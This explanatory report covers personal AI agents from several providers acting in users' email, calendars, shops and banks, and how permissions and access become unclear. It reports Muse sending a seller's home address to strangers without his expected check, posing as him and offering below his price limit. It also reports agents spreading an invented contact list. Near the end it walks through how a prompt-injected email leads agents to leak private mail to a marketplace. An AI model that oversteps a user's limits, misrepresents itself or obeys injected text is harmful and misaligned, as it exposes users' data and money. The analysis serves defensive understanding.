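# AI agents from several providers in a user's accounts: the risks when it is unclear who may do what

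## How agents from different providers get into a user's accounts

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats until the task is done. In the autumn of 2026, Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots, personal agents that read a user's mail, keep a calendar, book travel and buy things. To do this, an agent needs access to accounts the user holds elsewhere. An agent's provider is the company that supplies and runs it, and a service is the mailbox, bank or shop in which it acts.

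A person can connect two or three providers' agents to the same mailbox, and one provider's agent may pass part of its work to another company's. It can then be hard to tell what each agent may do, who allowed it and who can stop it. How an agent gets into an account largely determines what it can reach and how much of its activity the service can recognise as an agent's.

### The agent's loop and its tools

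Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each answer, an AI agent keeps working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the result, and starts again. ("Plans" here means that the model produces text that would count as a plan if a person had written it.) Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. A provider can also make the harness stop and wait for a person's approval.

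A tool is a function that the model can call. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, explains that many tools are wrappers around APIs, the interfaces that services already offer to other programs. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and which inputs it takes. A mailbox might offer one tool to search, one to read and one to send. If a user asks for an invoice, the model writes a request for the search tool that includes the sender's name, and the harness runs the search and returns the list of matching messages to the model as text. The model picks a message and calls the tool that reads it. A web browser can also serve as a tool, in which case the agent clicks and types on pages made for people.

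In conventional software, a click or a completed form leaves a fairly clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may get only a spoken sentence, or a forwarded email thread with "please sort this out" at the top, and has to infer what it is allowed to do. It also chooses how to do the task. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that different ways of reaching the same goal can involve different data and companies, so permission for one need not cover another. An agent may therefore exceed its permission while successfully completing a task.

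### Five terms and a plumber's invoice

Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay the plumber who fixed her boiler. She and the plumber had agreed on £180, and the invoice is somewhere in her mailbox.

*Access* is what the agent is technically able to read or do, which here might be ten years of mail and any payment that her bank login permits. *Authority* is what the agent is entitled to read or do on her behalf, which here is to find one invoice and pay one tradesman. In this ordinary example, the agent's access far exceeds its authority. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction when they separate the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has permission to take.

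In a *grant*, the user gives the agent part of her own authority under stated conditions. For example, she might let it read her mailbox and pay a particular plumber up to £200 this week. She cannot grant more authority than she has, and if she were acting for an employer, company policy would limit it further. An *approval* is her explicit yes to one sensitive action or to a wider grant. If the plumber's invoice comes to £240 because the boiler needed a new valve, the agent should stop and ask her, and her yes is an approval.

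*Prompt injection* is text in a message, page or file that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Suppose a user lets an agent read her email and pay her bills. A stranger sends her a message containing instructions for any agent that reads it, and the agent pays the stranger instead of her plumber. The stranger didn't need to steal her password, and the agent used only the access she had already given it.

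Such an agent breaks a simple rule that Zhou and Zhang describe: information can influence a decision without having any power to authorise one. The plumber's invoice may supply an amount, and a trusted address book may confirm who the plumber is, but neither can approve a payment to somebody else. The rule is hard to enforce because an agent chooses its sequence of operations as it goes, from text that contains both the user's instructions and the stranger's email. In a conventional program, the programmer fixes that sequence in code and keeps it separate from untrusted data.

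### Three ways in

#### Logging in as the user

The crudest method is to give the provider a password or let the agent use a password manager. The agent opens the service's website in a browser, often on a computer in the provider's cloud, fills in the login form and works through the pages. This works on almost any site because the site does not have to prepare anything. Muse uses this method when a service offers nothing better, according to InfoCity's *Meta выпустила ИИ-агента Muse для повседневных задач* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that Dots also sign in to websites with saved passwords.

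Once logged in, the agent has roughly the same access as the user. A bank's ordinary login page has no option to restrict an agent to, for example, paying plumbers. The agent's provider may set its own limits, but the provider enforces them, not the bank. Both companies say that the model never sees the password; Meta keeps it in a separate store that completes an authorised login. This protects the password from leaking through the model but doesn't limit what the agent can do once logged in.

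When an agent logs in with the user's password, the bank sees a customer logging in. It may notice that the connection comes from a data centre, but it records the payment under the customer's name. South warns that agents often act indistinguishably from users, and that agents which operate a browser bypass the controls that services have built into their APIs. If two providers' agents use the same password, the bank has little to tell them apart by, and a user who wants to shut out only one will probably have to change the password that both use.

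#### Approving an access token

The better-established method for consumer services is OAuth, a standard by which a service lets an outside application in without giving it the password. It works in a few steps:

1. The agent sends the user to the service's own sign-in page, and she signs in there.
2. The service shows her what the agent is asking for, for example to read her mail but not to send any.
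3. She agrees, and the service issues an access token, a credential for that one application.
4. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the service checks the request against the token's scope, meaning the set of operations and data that it covers.

The user can revoke the access token later without changing her password. Meta says a Muse user can, for example, let the agent read her email but not send any.

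The service can now identify which application is making a request, for which user, and with what scope. It can refuse a request outside that scope regardless of what the agent's model outputs, and it can revoke one application's access without affecting the others.

A token that permits reading mail covers both a plumber's invoice and letters from a divorce lawyer, so a request for either looks equally proper, whatever the agent's task is. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in today's industry protocols as coarse-grained, and contrast them with research designs that tie permission to individual operations. Dots search the connected apps for ways to be useful even when the user has set no task, though according to The Indian Express they can only read in this mode.

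Sometimes there is no separate consent screen. When a user signs up to Muse with an existing Meta account, any Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts she keeps in the same Accounts Centre connect automatically. Meta discloses this, and she can manage the link afterwards, but a list of the permissions she remembers granting would not include it.

#### Going through a connector

A connector is a program that links the agent to the service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for building connectors, and South judged in October 2025 that it was more widely adopted than its rivals. An MCP server mainly offers an agent resources, which are read-only data such as files, and tools, which are functions that the model can call. When the agent connects to the server and calls a tool, the server sends the request to the service.

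The agent connects to an MCP server, and the server connects to the user's service. Each connection needs its own proof of identity. MCP's first design included no authentication. Its developers later chose OAuth for the connection between agent and server, and recommended that servers leave identity checks to a dedicated sign-in system. South found no complete standard for the connection between server and service, and many developers had written their own solutions.

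How much a service can see about an agent depends on who runs the connector. A service that runs its own MCP server can see the agent's client connect, much as it can with a token. If a third company runs the server, the service may see only that company's connector, not which agents are using it or how many. Even the server's operator may not know whose clients are connecting, because MCP adopted a form of open registration in which any client can sign itself up and receive credentials. South calls the result a critical security flaw because it fills the server's records with anonymous clients.

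#### How the routes mix

A single agent may use all of these in one afternoon. InfoCity reports that Muse uses a built-in connector if there is one, then the service's public API with credentials that the user supplies, and the browser if there is no API. The API credential might be a narrow token or a key that gives full access to the account. A user who says that she has "connected" her agent to a shop could therefore mean any of these kinds of access.

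Another option is to give the agent its own identity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI is previewing specialist Dots with their own credentials for companies, and has tested them internally on procurement and invoice processing. Personal Dots are due to receive their own email addresses, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). This is close to South's recommendation that an agent should prove whom it acts for and remain distinguishable from that person. An email address alone makes the agent distinguishable but does not prove whom it acts for.

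### What "several providers" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, which need different remedies.

**A user can run agents from several companies.** She might have Muse for shopping and a Dot for work, both of which read the same mailbox and calendar. The Indian Express also lists Instinct, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Autopilot among the competitors, so many combinations are possible. The agents can affect one another without a common protocol. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent influences another as a link, including files that both can read and write. For example, Muse might enter a delivery slot in the calendar, and the Dot might find a clash and move a meeting, even if their providers have no agreement about this. Each provider can show the user its own agent's permissions, and she can see both agents' permissions in the mailbox if both connected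 with tokens.

**One company's agent calls another company's tool or agent.** The user deals with a single provider, whose agent passes on part of the work. RTTNews reports that by December 2026 Dots could connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. Another company's tool may simply return an answer, or it may be an agent that runs its own loop. A separate standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), covers the second case. Passing on a grant in this way is called delegation.

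Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. The assistant needs one permission to read the records. It needs separate permissions to disclose them to an outside company's service for processing, to show the draft to a second agent for review, and to deliver the report to its recipient. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next. The user who asked for the report may have had only the reading of the records in mind.

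**A user's agent may deal with an agent that works for someone else.** Meta's Muse for Small Business can start conversations with customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*, and a customer may well have her own agent reply. In the same article, Meta's Alexandr Wang says that Muse negotiated one cable bill down by $85 a month. The cable company could just as easily use software to negotiate its side. Reid and colleagues found that consumers' agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. In these exchanges, the two sides want different things. The user's agent has to read the other agent's messages to do business, but it must treat them as untrusted text and not obey instructions in them.

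Reid and colleagues classify such systems by the minimum set of rules that all their agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a framework, or no one may have authority over the whole system. An agent that calls another company's tool is usually covered by a contract or a platform's terms, but one that deals with strangers on the open web may not be covered by any rules. The scheme is made for organisations, so it doesn't fit the woman with Muse and a Dot in one mailbox well. She alone governs both agents, and she has no security department to help her.

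### How many people and firms are doing this

Muse became available in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Sensor Tower estimated that it had 902,000 downloads in six days and 3.4 million by 25 September, according to TelecomTalk's *Meta Muse AI App Surges in Popularity*. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* used internal Meta data from the first weeks and found that more than 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week.

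Mark Zuckerberg gave the largest number on Meta's call with investors in late October, when he claimed that Muse had drawn over 10 million users since launch and that about a quarter of them were active daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. The total is Meta's own count and appears to include people who tried Muse and left; a quarter of it is about 2.5 million daily users. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that more than a quarter of users had shopped with Muse and that the average purchase was above $200. It also quotes a Gartner analyst who thinks it is "too soon to tell" how widely people will shop this way. Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November with partners including Trainline, Ocado and easyJet, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK*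 (2026).

OpenAI released Dots on 29 September. Each user could have only one at first, but Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that people would soon be able to control several. The Free Press Journal reports that Dots went first to subscribers on two of the more expensive plans and connected to more than 4,000 apps. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, OpenAI announced Dots for Plus subscribers worldwide, opened them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and made them available by default on the Enterprise plan, so an employee may have access to an agent without having asked for one. RTTNews reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, though not all of them necessarily use Dots. None of these figures shows how many people have two companies' agents in the same account.

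Firms were more cautious in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and agent start-ups, and found that firms commonly used agents in two ways: to help staff with work that a person or a program can check, and to deal with customers within narrow limits. Firms had many agents but rarely connected them to each other deliberately. When a customer-service system contained several agents, one typically handed the case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. Coding was an exception, because commercial coding agents already start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

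This evidence is weaker than a survey would be, since the study thanks ten people by name for describing industry practice. It also dates from 10 August, four weeks before Muse came out. It may apply less to consumers, who do not need a risk department's approval to install an agent. Still, it fits what is known about the products. The links that Reid and colleagues did find between different employees' agents were mostly unplanned, and ran through documents, calendars and code that the agents shared.

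## Establishing who gave which agent permission for what

To judge the risk of an agent, one first has to know what its user allowed it to do. People grant access on consent screens and in chat messages over several months and soon forget the details, so it is safer to keep a written record for each pair of agent and service. Someone with two agents that both use her mailbox, her calendar and one shop would keep six short records.

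Each record answers seven questions:

1. Who gave the grant?
2. To which agent?
3. On whose behalf does the agent act?
4. Which operations and data does the grant cover?
5. Until when does it last?
6. May the agent pass it on?
7. Who can withdraw it?

Most answers take one line. For each, it helps to write down both what the user meant to allow and what the service actually lets the agent do.

### A completed record

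Suppose that the woman with the broken boiler connected her agent to her mailbox by approving an access token. Her record for that pair might look like this:

| Question | What she meant | What the mailbox permits |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the grant? | She did, on 3 November | The account holder, on the consent screen, on 3 November |
| To which agent? | Her personal agent | One application, under its provider's name |
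| On whose behalf? | Her own, as a householder | The account holder's; some of the mail concerns her job |
| Which operations and data? | Find and read one plumber's invoice | Search and read all mail, but send none |
| Until when? | Until the plumber has his money | Until someone revokes the token |
| May the agent pass it on? | No | The mailbox has no control over a message once the agent has read it |
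| Who can withdraw it? | She can | The account holder, in the mailbox's security settings |

The columns list the same person granting access to the same agent, but they differ on how much mail the grant covers and how long it lasts. She probably can't limit the token to a single invoice, but she can revoke it once the plumber is paid, and she is more likely to do so if she has written down an end date. Access to her bank account needs a separate record, since the agent may get it by a different route and can do different damage there.

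She can fill in the right-hand column from the mailbox's list of connected applications and the permissions page in the agent's settings. An agent that logs in with her password won't appear in the mailbox's list, so she also has to check which passwords she has given to agents. If she can't find an answer, she should write "unknown" and treat it as a reason to look further or disconnect the agent.

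Revoking an agent's token stops new requests, but Zhou and Zhang describe several things that can outlast a withdrawn permission: a message waiting in a queue, a stored copy of a document, or a second agent still working on its part of the task. More than one person may also have authorised the same agent. In VERA, a research design that Zhou and Zhang survey, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent grant remains valid, so two people may both have to withdraw their permission to end that access.

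Withdrawing an agent's permission also does not erase the data its provider already has. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto as saying that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. The report gives an example from OpenAI, where a user can turn off memory sharing between Dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent received before.

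### How permission becomes unclear

When an agent uses its user's login, its activity looks like the user's own. On the day Muse came out, Meta's engineers wrote that its browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Meta was referring to advertising, since what Muse does can influence the ads its user sees. But with a shared login, a shop's order history also may not show whether the user, her Muse or her Dot placed an order that nobody remembers.

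Standing permissions are also a problem, because they cover actions the user has not seen. Agents often ask before a sensitive step, and they may let the user agree once or always, choices that differ on the screen by a word or two. Agreeing once approves only the action shown, while "always" also covers later actions, such as future messages to people the user has not yet met, and usually has no end date.

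An agent may also assume that it may disclose information it holds. It might need its user's home address to book a plumber, but that doesn't give it permission to share the address with any stranger who asks. A broad scope such as "read mail" or "manage listings" does not specify whom the agent may tell about what it has read.

Finally, a service may refuse access to an agent that the user has authorized. JPMorgan Chase does not permit outside agents to log in with its customers' credentials, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. A customer can tell her agent to pay a bill there, but she may not have the authority to let it into her account.

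### Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* uses Robb's screenshots to reconstruct what happened with one of them, a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. A buyer named Usman agreed to collect it between 8 and 10 pm, and Robb's account sent him the address. Usman reached Robb's building at about 9:15. At 9:27, an automatic reply from the account told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

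Usman thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Robb knew nothing about the sale until Muse messaged him about the failed pickup late that night.

It took longer to establish what Robb had permitted, and his account changed. On 28 September, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) judged that the screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. By then, David Singleton, a Meta executive, had offered to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's report, Robb said that he had entered his address as the pickup location but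 had never allowed Muse to share it with buyers.

Robb corrected himself after Singleton got involved. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that Muse had prepared a message template containing the pickup address, and that Robb had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He had expected Muse to check with him before giving out the address. Muse sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer", so Usman may not have been the only stranger to receive it.

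The Associated Press gives a slightly different version in the Los Angeles Times, in which Robb granted the "always allow" permissions when he first let Muse onto his Marketplace profile. The profile already contained his pickup address. In both reports he chose "always" and still expected to be asked, but they differ on what he approved. If the Associated Press is right, the mistake was easier to make, because someone who approves access to a profile may not think about the address at all, while a template at least lets them read the words that will go out.

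Muse also wrote that it "never asked for consent", according to Bot Mutiny. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce such an apology whenever a user complains, whatever settings were in force that evening. The statement also fits Robb's corrected account, because an agent with a standing permission would have no reason to ask.

According to that account, some of the seven questions have easy answers. Robb gave the permission, Muse received it, and Muse acted on his behalf, although the buyer didn't know he was dealing with an agent. The problem was which operations and data the permission covered. Robb wanted Muse to handle enquiries but to check with him before accepting an offer or revealing where he lived. The permission he actually gave let Muse send the address without asking again, and "always" set no end date.

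None of the reports mentions a second agent to which Muse could have passed its permission, but at least one stranger did receive the address. Robb could withdraw the permission, but he could not take the address back from anyone who had received it. He first told Muse in the chat not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and later disconnected it from most of his apps.

In another of Robb's listings, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would accept $100 less than the minimum price he had set. Meta acknowledged the agent's error to the Associated Press and did not comment further. Robb's limit was clear, and Muse went against it. A careful record might have alerted Robb to the standing permission that released his address, but it could not have stopped an agent from ignoring his price limit.

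Apart from Meta's admission about the price, the public evidence consists mainly of Robb's screenshots, his changing recollections and Usman's account. It supports the modest conclusion that Robb, who reviews technology for a living, misunderstood what he had allowed and found out only after a stranger had come to his building.

### Jason Aten's text messages

Robb and the company eventually agreed that he had given permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, never agreed that he had given it. After installing Muse's Mac application, he found that the agent could read all his text messages, although he thought he had "explicitly" refused it access. Engadget reports that he looked into it and learned the application had synced the messages from his computer.

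Singleton answered that message syncing is opt-in, implying that Aten had turned it on. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, also called the integration "entirely opt-in". According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that a user has to enable both a Messages connector in Muse and Apple's "Full Disk Access", a security setting that lets an application read other applications' data. Aten says he did not grant those permissions.

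A dated log of the two settings would help considerably to settle this. Without one, readers have to weigh a company's description of how its product works against a user's memory of what he clicked. Robb's first recollection turned out to be wrong, which makes Meta's explanation worth taking seriously but doesn't prove that Aten made the same mistake. Aten also wrote that even if he had unknowingly clicked something that turned syncing on, it would still be "really bad", because a system should not surprise people in this way. A setting that is switched on proves that an agent has access, but it is much weaker evidence that the user meant to give it.

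Apple seems to share the concern. On 2 October it said it would introduce new Mac controls because agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It did not name Muse or any other agent.

Text messages also make it harder to establish on whose behalf an agent acts. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out in the same report that an agent that reads a user's texts also reads what friends and family sent, even if they never agreed to it. Aten could at most give permission for himself. A record for such a connection should therefore list the other people whose information the agent can see.

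### When the user agrees and the service objects

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders for her. Amazon sued Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Nobody involved in the case seriously doubts that the users gave permission. The courts had to consider whether that permission was enough to give the assistant access.

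#### What each side argued

In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that the company was deliberately preventing it from identifying Comet, and so interfering with its efforts to manage security risks. Amazon also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. It also said that Comet made shopping worse, for example by giving customers no option to add a product to an existing delivery.

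Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet's users out because agents don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Perplexity's main legal argument, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), was that Comet's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers.

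A customer has Amazon's permission to use her own account, so if she is the one who "accesses" Amazon when her agent shops, there may be no unauthorised access. If Perplexity is the one accessing it, Amazon has a strong precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users voluntarily gave that party their credentials, as a legal alert on Mondaq explains. If the third party continues after a letter telling it to stop, its access is unauthorised.

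#### The rulings

Amazon won at first. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet out of customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The law firm Cooley concluded in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that if a website prohibits agents from entering user accounts, an agent that continues may break the law even with the user's permission.

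The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the order on hold, so it never took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. At the later hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. Another judge remarked that the 1986 law was not really built to consider AI.

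On 4 August 2026 the appeals court set the injunction aside. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* sets out the reasoning, which followed the path of the data:

- The user directs the assistant through her own browser, and that browser communicates with Amazon.
- The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
- The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

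The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon. The law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which they read to mean a person rather than a tool. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They reasoned that a broader reading would take the law far from its purpose of preventing hacking and could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

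#### What the August ruling leaves open

This was the first ruling on the question by a federal appeals court, and it is narrow. The judges were ruling on a temporary order, so they considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on its hacking claims. They also limited the decision to the facts before them and expected the legal understanding of agents to change with the technology.

Those facts may not fit the newer agents. The court described Comet's assistant as working through the user's own browser, but Muse and Dots run on dedicated cloud computers, according to the Los Angeles Times. When Muse opens a shop's website, the shop is presumably contacted by a cloud machine that the user neither owns nor operates. Search Engine Journal takes the August ruling to mean that the shopper, not the agent's vendor, is accessing the site. Extending that reading to an agent like Muse is plausible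 but not certain. A court could decide that the user is still in charge wherever the browser runs, or that the vendor is now the one accessing the site.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. The complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can show that those servers did contact its own, the court's August reasoning would lose its main factual support.

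Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss Amazon's amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. This decision does not mean that Amazon has proved those claims.

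#### Amazon's block on Muse

A service can block an agent without first winning a hacking case. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse, and people who had sent it to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon complained, much as it had about Comet, that Meta had not told it Muse would visit its store, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already addressed the last point when it launched Muse, saying that it keeps passwords and payment methods in separate storage, hidden from the agent. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity's position is closer to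 the view that customers may choose who shops for them.

Both comparisons have some force, but the contract favours Amazon here. The Conditions of Use are an agreement between Amazon and the shopper, and Search Engine Journal points out that Meta is not a party to it. Amazon complains about Meta's conduct, but the rule it is enforcing binds the shopper. If sending Muse breaks that rule, she is in breach rather than Meta, even though she may never have read the clause and Meta designed the agent that did not follow it.

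A record of permissions may therefore need to include two decisions, the user's and the service's. For Muse and Amazon, a user would record that she had allowed Muse to shop there and that Amazon had refused. As long as Amazon blocks Muse, she has to place her orders there herself.

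## Tracing what several agents can do together

A record of what each agent can do in each service does not show what becomes possible when one agent writes something that another reads. In a hypothetical example from an article on delegation by the technology publisher O'Reilly, a company lets an agent read its first-quarter revenue. That agent delegates the drawing of a chart to a second agent, which sends the figures to an outside company's drawing service. Each agent does what its job seems to require, but the figures leave the company although nobody decided to send them.

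The example involves no attacker and no broken software. The harm comes from combining permission to read revenue figures with permission to use an outside drawing service. Either permission would do little harm without the other, but together they let the figures reach outsiders. Finding such combinations requires following the data from where it is kept to where outsiders can see it.

### Four agents in one household

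Suppose that the woman with the broken boiler now has four agents, each from a different provider.

| Agent | Its job | What it can read | Where it can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps her diary | Her mailbox, including sent mail | Her calendar |
| B | Sells things she no longer needs | Her calendar, to see when she is at home | A public marketplace |
| C | Watches her spending | Her bank data | A shared folder |
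| D | Handles paperwork | The shared folder | Email to anyone, from her address |

If only she and her agents can open the calendar and the folder, and A can't invite guests to an appointment, then no single agent can pass her mail or bank data to outsiders. (An invitation is an email, so an agent that can invite guests can already reach outsiders.) A and C can read the sensitive data but can write only to private places. B and D can reach outsiders but can't open the mailbox or the bank account.

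She can find out what the four can do together with a pencil and a sheet of paper:

1. Write down everything each agent can read and everywhere it can write. Use what the service permits, which may be more than she meant to allow.
2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can write something that the second can read.
3. Mark the sensitive data, and mark the exits, meaning the places where outsiders can see what an agent writes.
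4. Start at each kind of sensitive data and follow the arrows until they reach an exit or stop.

The second step produces three arrows. A can pass something to B through the calendar, and C can pass something to D through the folder. The third arrow, from D to A, is easy to miss. When D sends an email, a copy lands in her sent mail, which A reads.

She has two kinds of sensitive data, mail and bank data, and two exits, the marketplace and outgoing email. That makes four possible routes, of which three are open:

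| Route | How the data could travel | Open? |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to marketplace | A copies it to the calendar, B posts it | Yes |
| Bank to email | C writes it to the folder, D sends it | Yes |
| Bank to marketplace | C writes it to the folder, D emails it, A copies it from sent mail to the calendar, B posts it | Yes |
| Mailbox to email | A writes only to the calendar, which D can't read | No |

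Information can pass from her bank to the marketplace through all four agents, which she would probably not guess from four separate permission screens. Each step could happen on an ordinary day. C summarises October's spending, and D emails the summary to her accountant. A finds the sent message and adds a calendar reminder that the accountant has the figures, with the closing balance in the notes. B then checks the calendar for a free evening to offer a buyer, so her bank balance is in its context while it writes a public listing.

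B will usually leave the balance out. An open route shows that data can get out, but not how often it will. Some routes are also intentional. She wants D to send bank figures to her accountant, but the same permission lets D send them to anybody.

### Where to cut

If she stops A from writing to the calendar, she closes both routes to the marketplace, because both pass through that hand-off. The route from the bank to email stays open. Removing only A's access to sent mail would not close the route from the bank to the marketplace, because D could still email the figures to her, and A would find them in her inbox.

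She needs at least two changes to close all three routes, because the route from the mailbox to the marketplace and the route from the bank to email share no agent or channel.

The drawing also shows when a fix leaves a route open. If she lets D send mail only to her own address, D can no longer email the bank figures to anyone else. But D can still send them to her inbox, which A reads, so they can still reach the marketplace.

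A drawing goes out of date when she adds an agent or a connection. Suppose she lets B read the shared folder because she keeps photographs there of things she wants to sell. B can now read C's spending summaries directly, so stopping A from writing to the calendar no longer keeps bank data off the marketplace.

### How many hand-offs to look for

With four agents, each could pass something to the other three, which makes at most 4 × 3 = 12 one-way hand-offs. With eight agents, the maximum is 8 × 7 = 56. Doubling the number of agents therefore more than quadruples the number of possible hand-offs to check.

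However, one agent can pass data to another only if the second reads something the first has written, no matter how much access each has. In the household above, just three of the 12 hand-offs exist. If all four agents could both read and write the shared folder, that single channel would make all 12 possible and would also open the route from the mailbox to email. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to the risk, and it is more useful to ask which places several agents can both read and write.

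Mistakes also spread through such places, as Reid and colleagues show with a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another company's model, Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list and created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. These models are old now, and the only harm was wasted time, but the file was enough to spread one agent's error to agents built on another company's models.

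### The confused deputy

In the household example, the data leaks by accident. A stranger can also cause a leak deliberately, without stealing a password or breaking into anything, by getting an agent to misuse its legitimate access. Computer scientists call a program tricked this way a *confused deputy*. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

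The program in his story was a compiler, which turns the code that programmers write into something a computer can run. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, go through what went wrong:

1. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, because it recorded how much computer time each customer used. Customers had no such permission.
2. The compiler also offered to save debugging notes in a file of the customer's choice.
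3. A customer gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the debugging notes overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission from the company to write to the billing file and from the customer to write to his own files. When it saved the notes, it was working for the customer but used the company's permission. The operating system checked which program was writing but could not check whom it was writing for.

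Hardy suggests in his subtitle that this problem is why "capabilities" might have been invented. A capability combines a file's name with permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to hand over his own permission to write to the file he named, and he had no such permission for the billing file.

#### The same mistake with agents

An agent that reads mail from strangers is in much the same position as the compiler. In the household example, it could go like this:

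1. A stranger sends the woman an email that contains a prompt injection.
2. A follows the injected instructions and copies a private message into the calendar. The mailbox and the calendar both check A's access tokens and find them valid.
3. B reads the calendar entry, treats the text as part of its task and posts it. The marketplace finds that B may post.
4. The stranger reads the listing.

The stranger had no right to read her mail or post in her name, and never held a credential for either. The stranger relied on A's permission for one and B's for the other.

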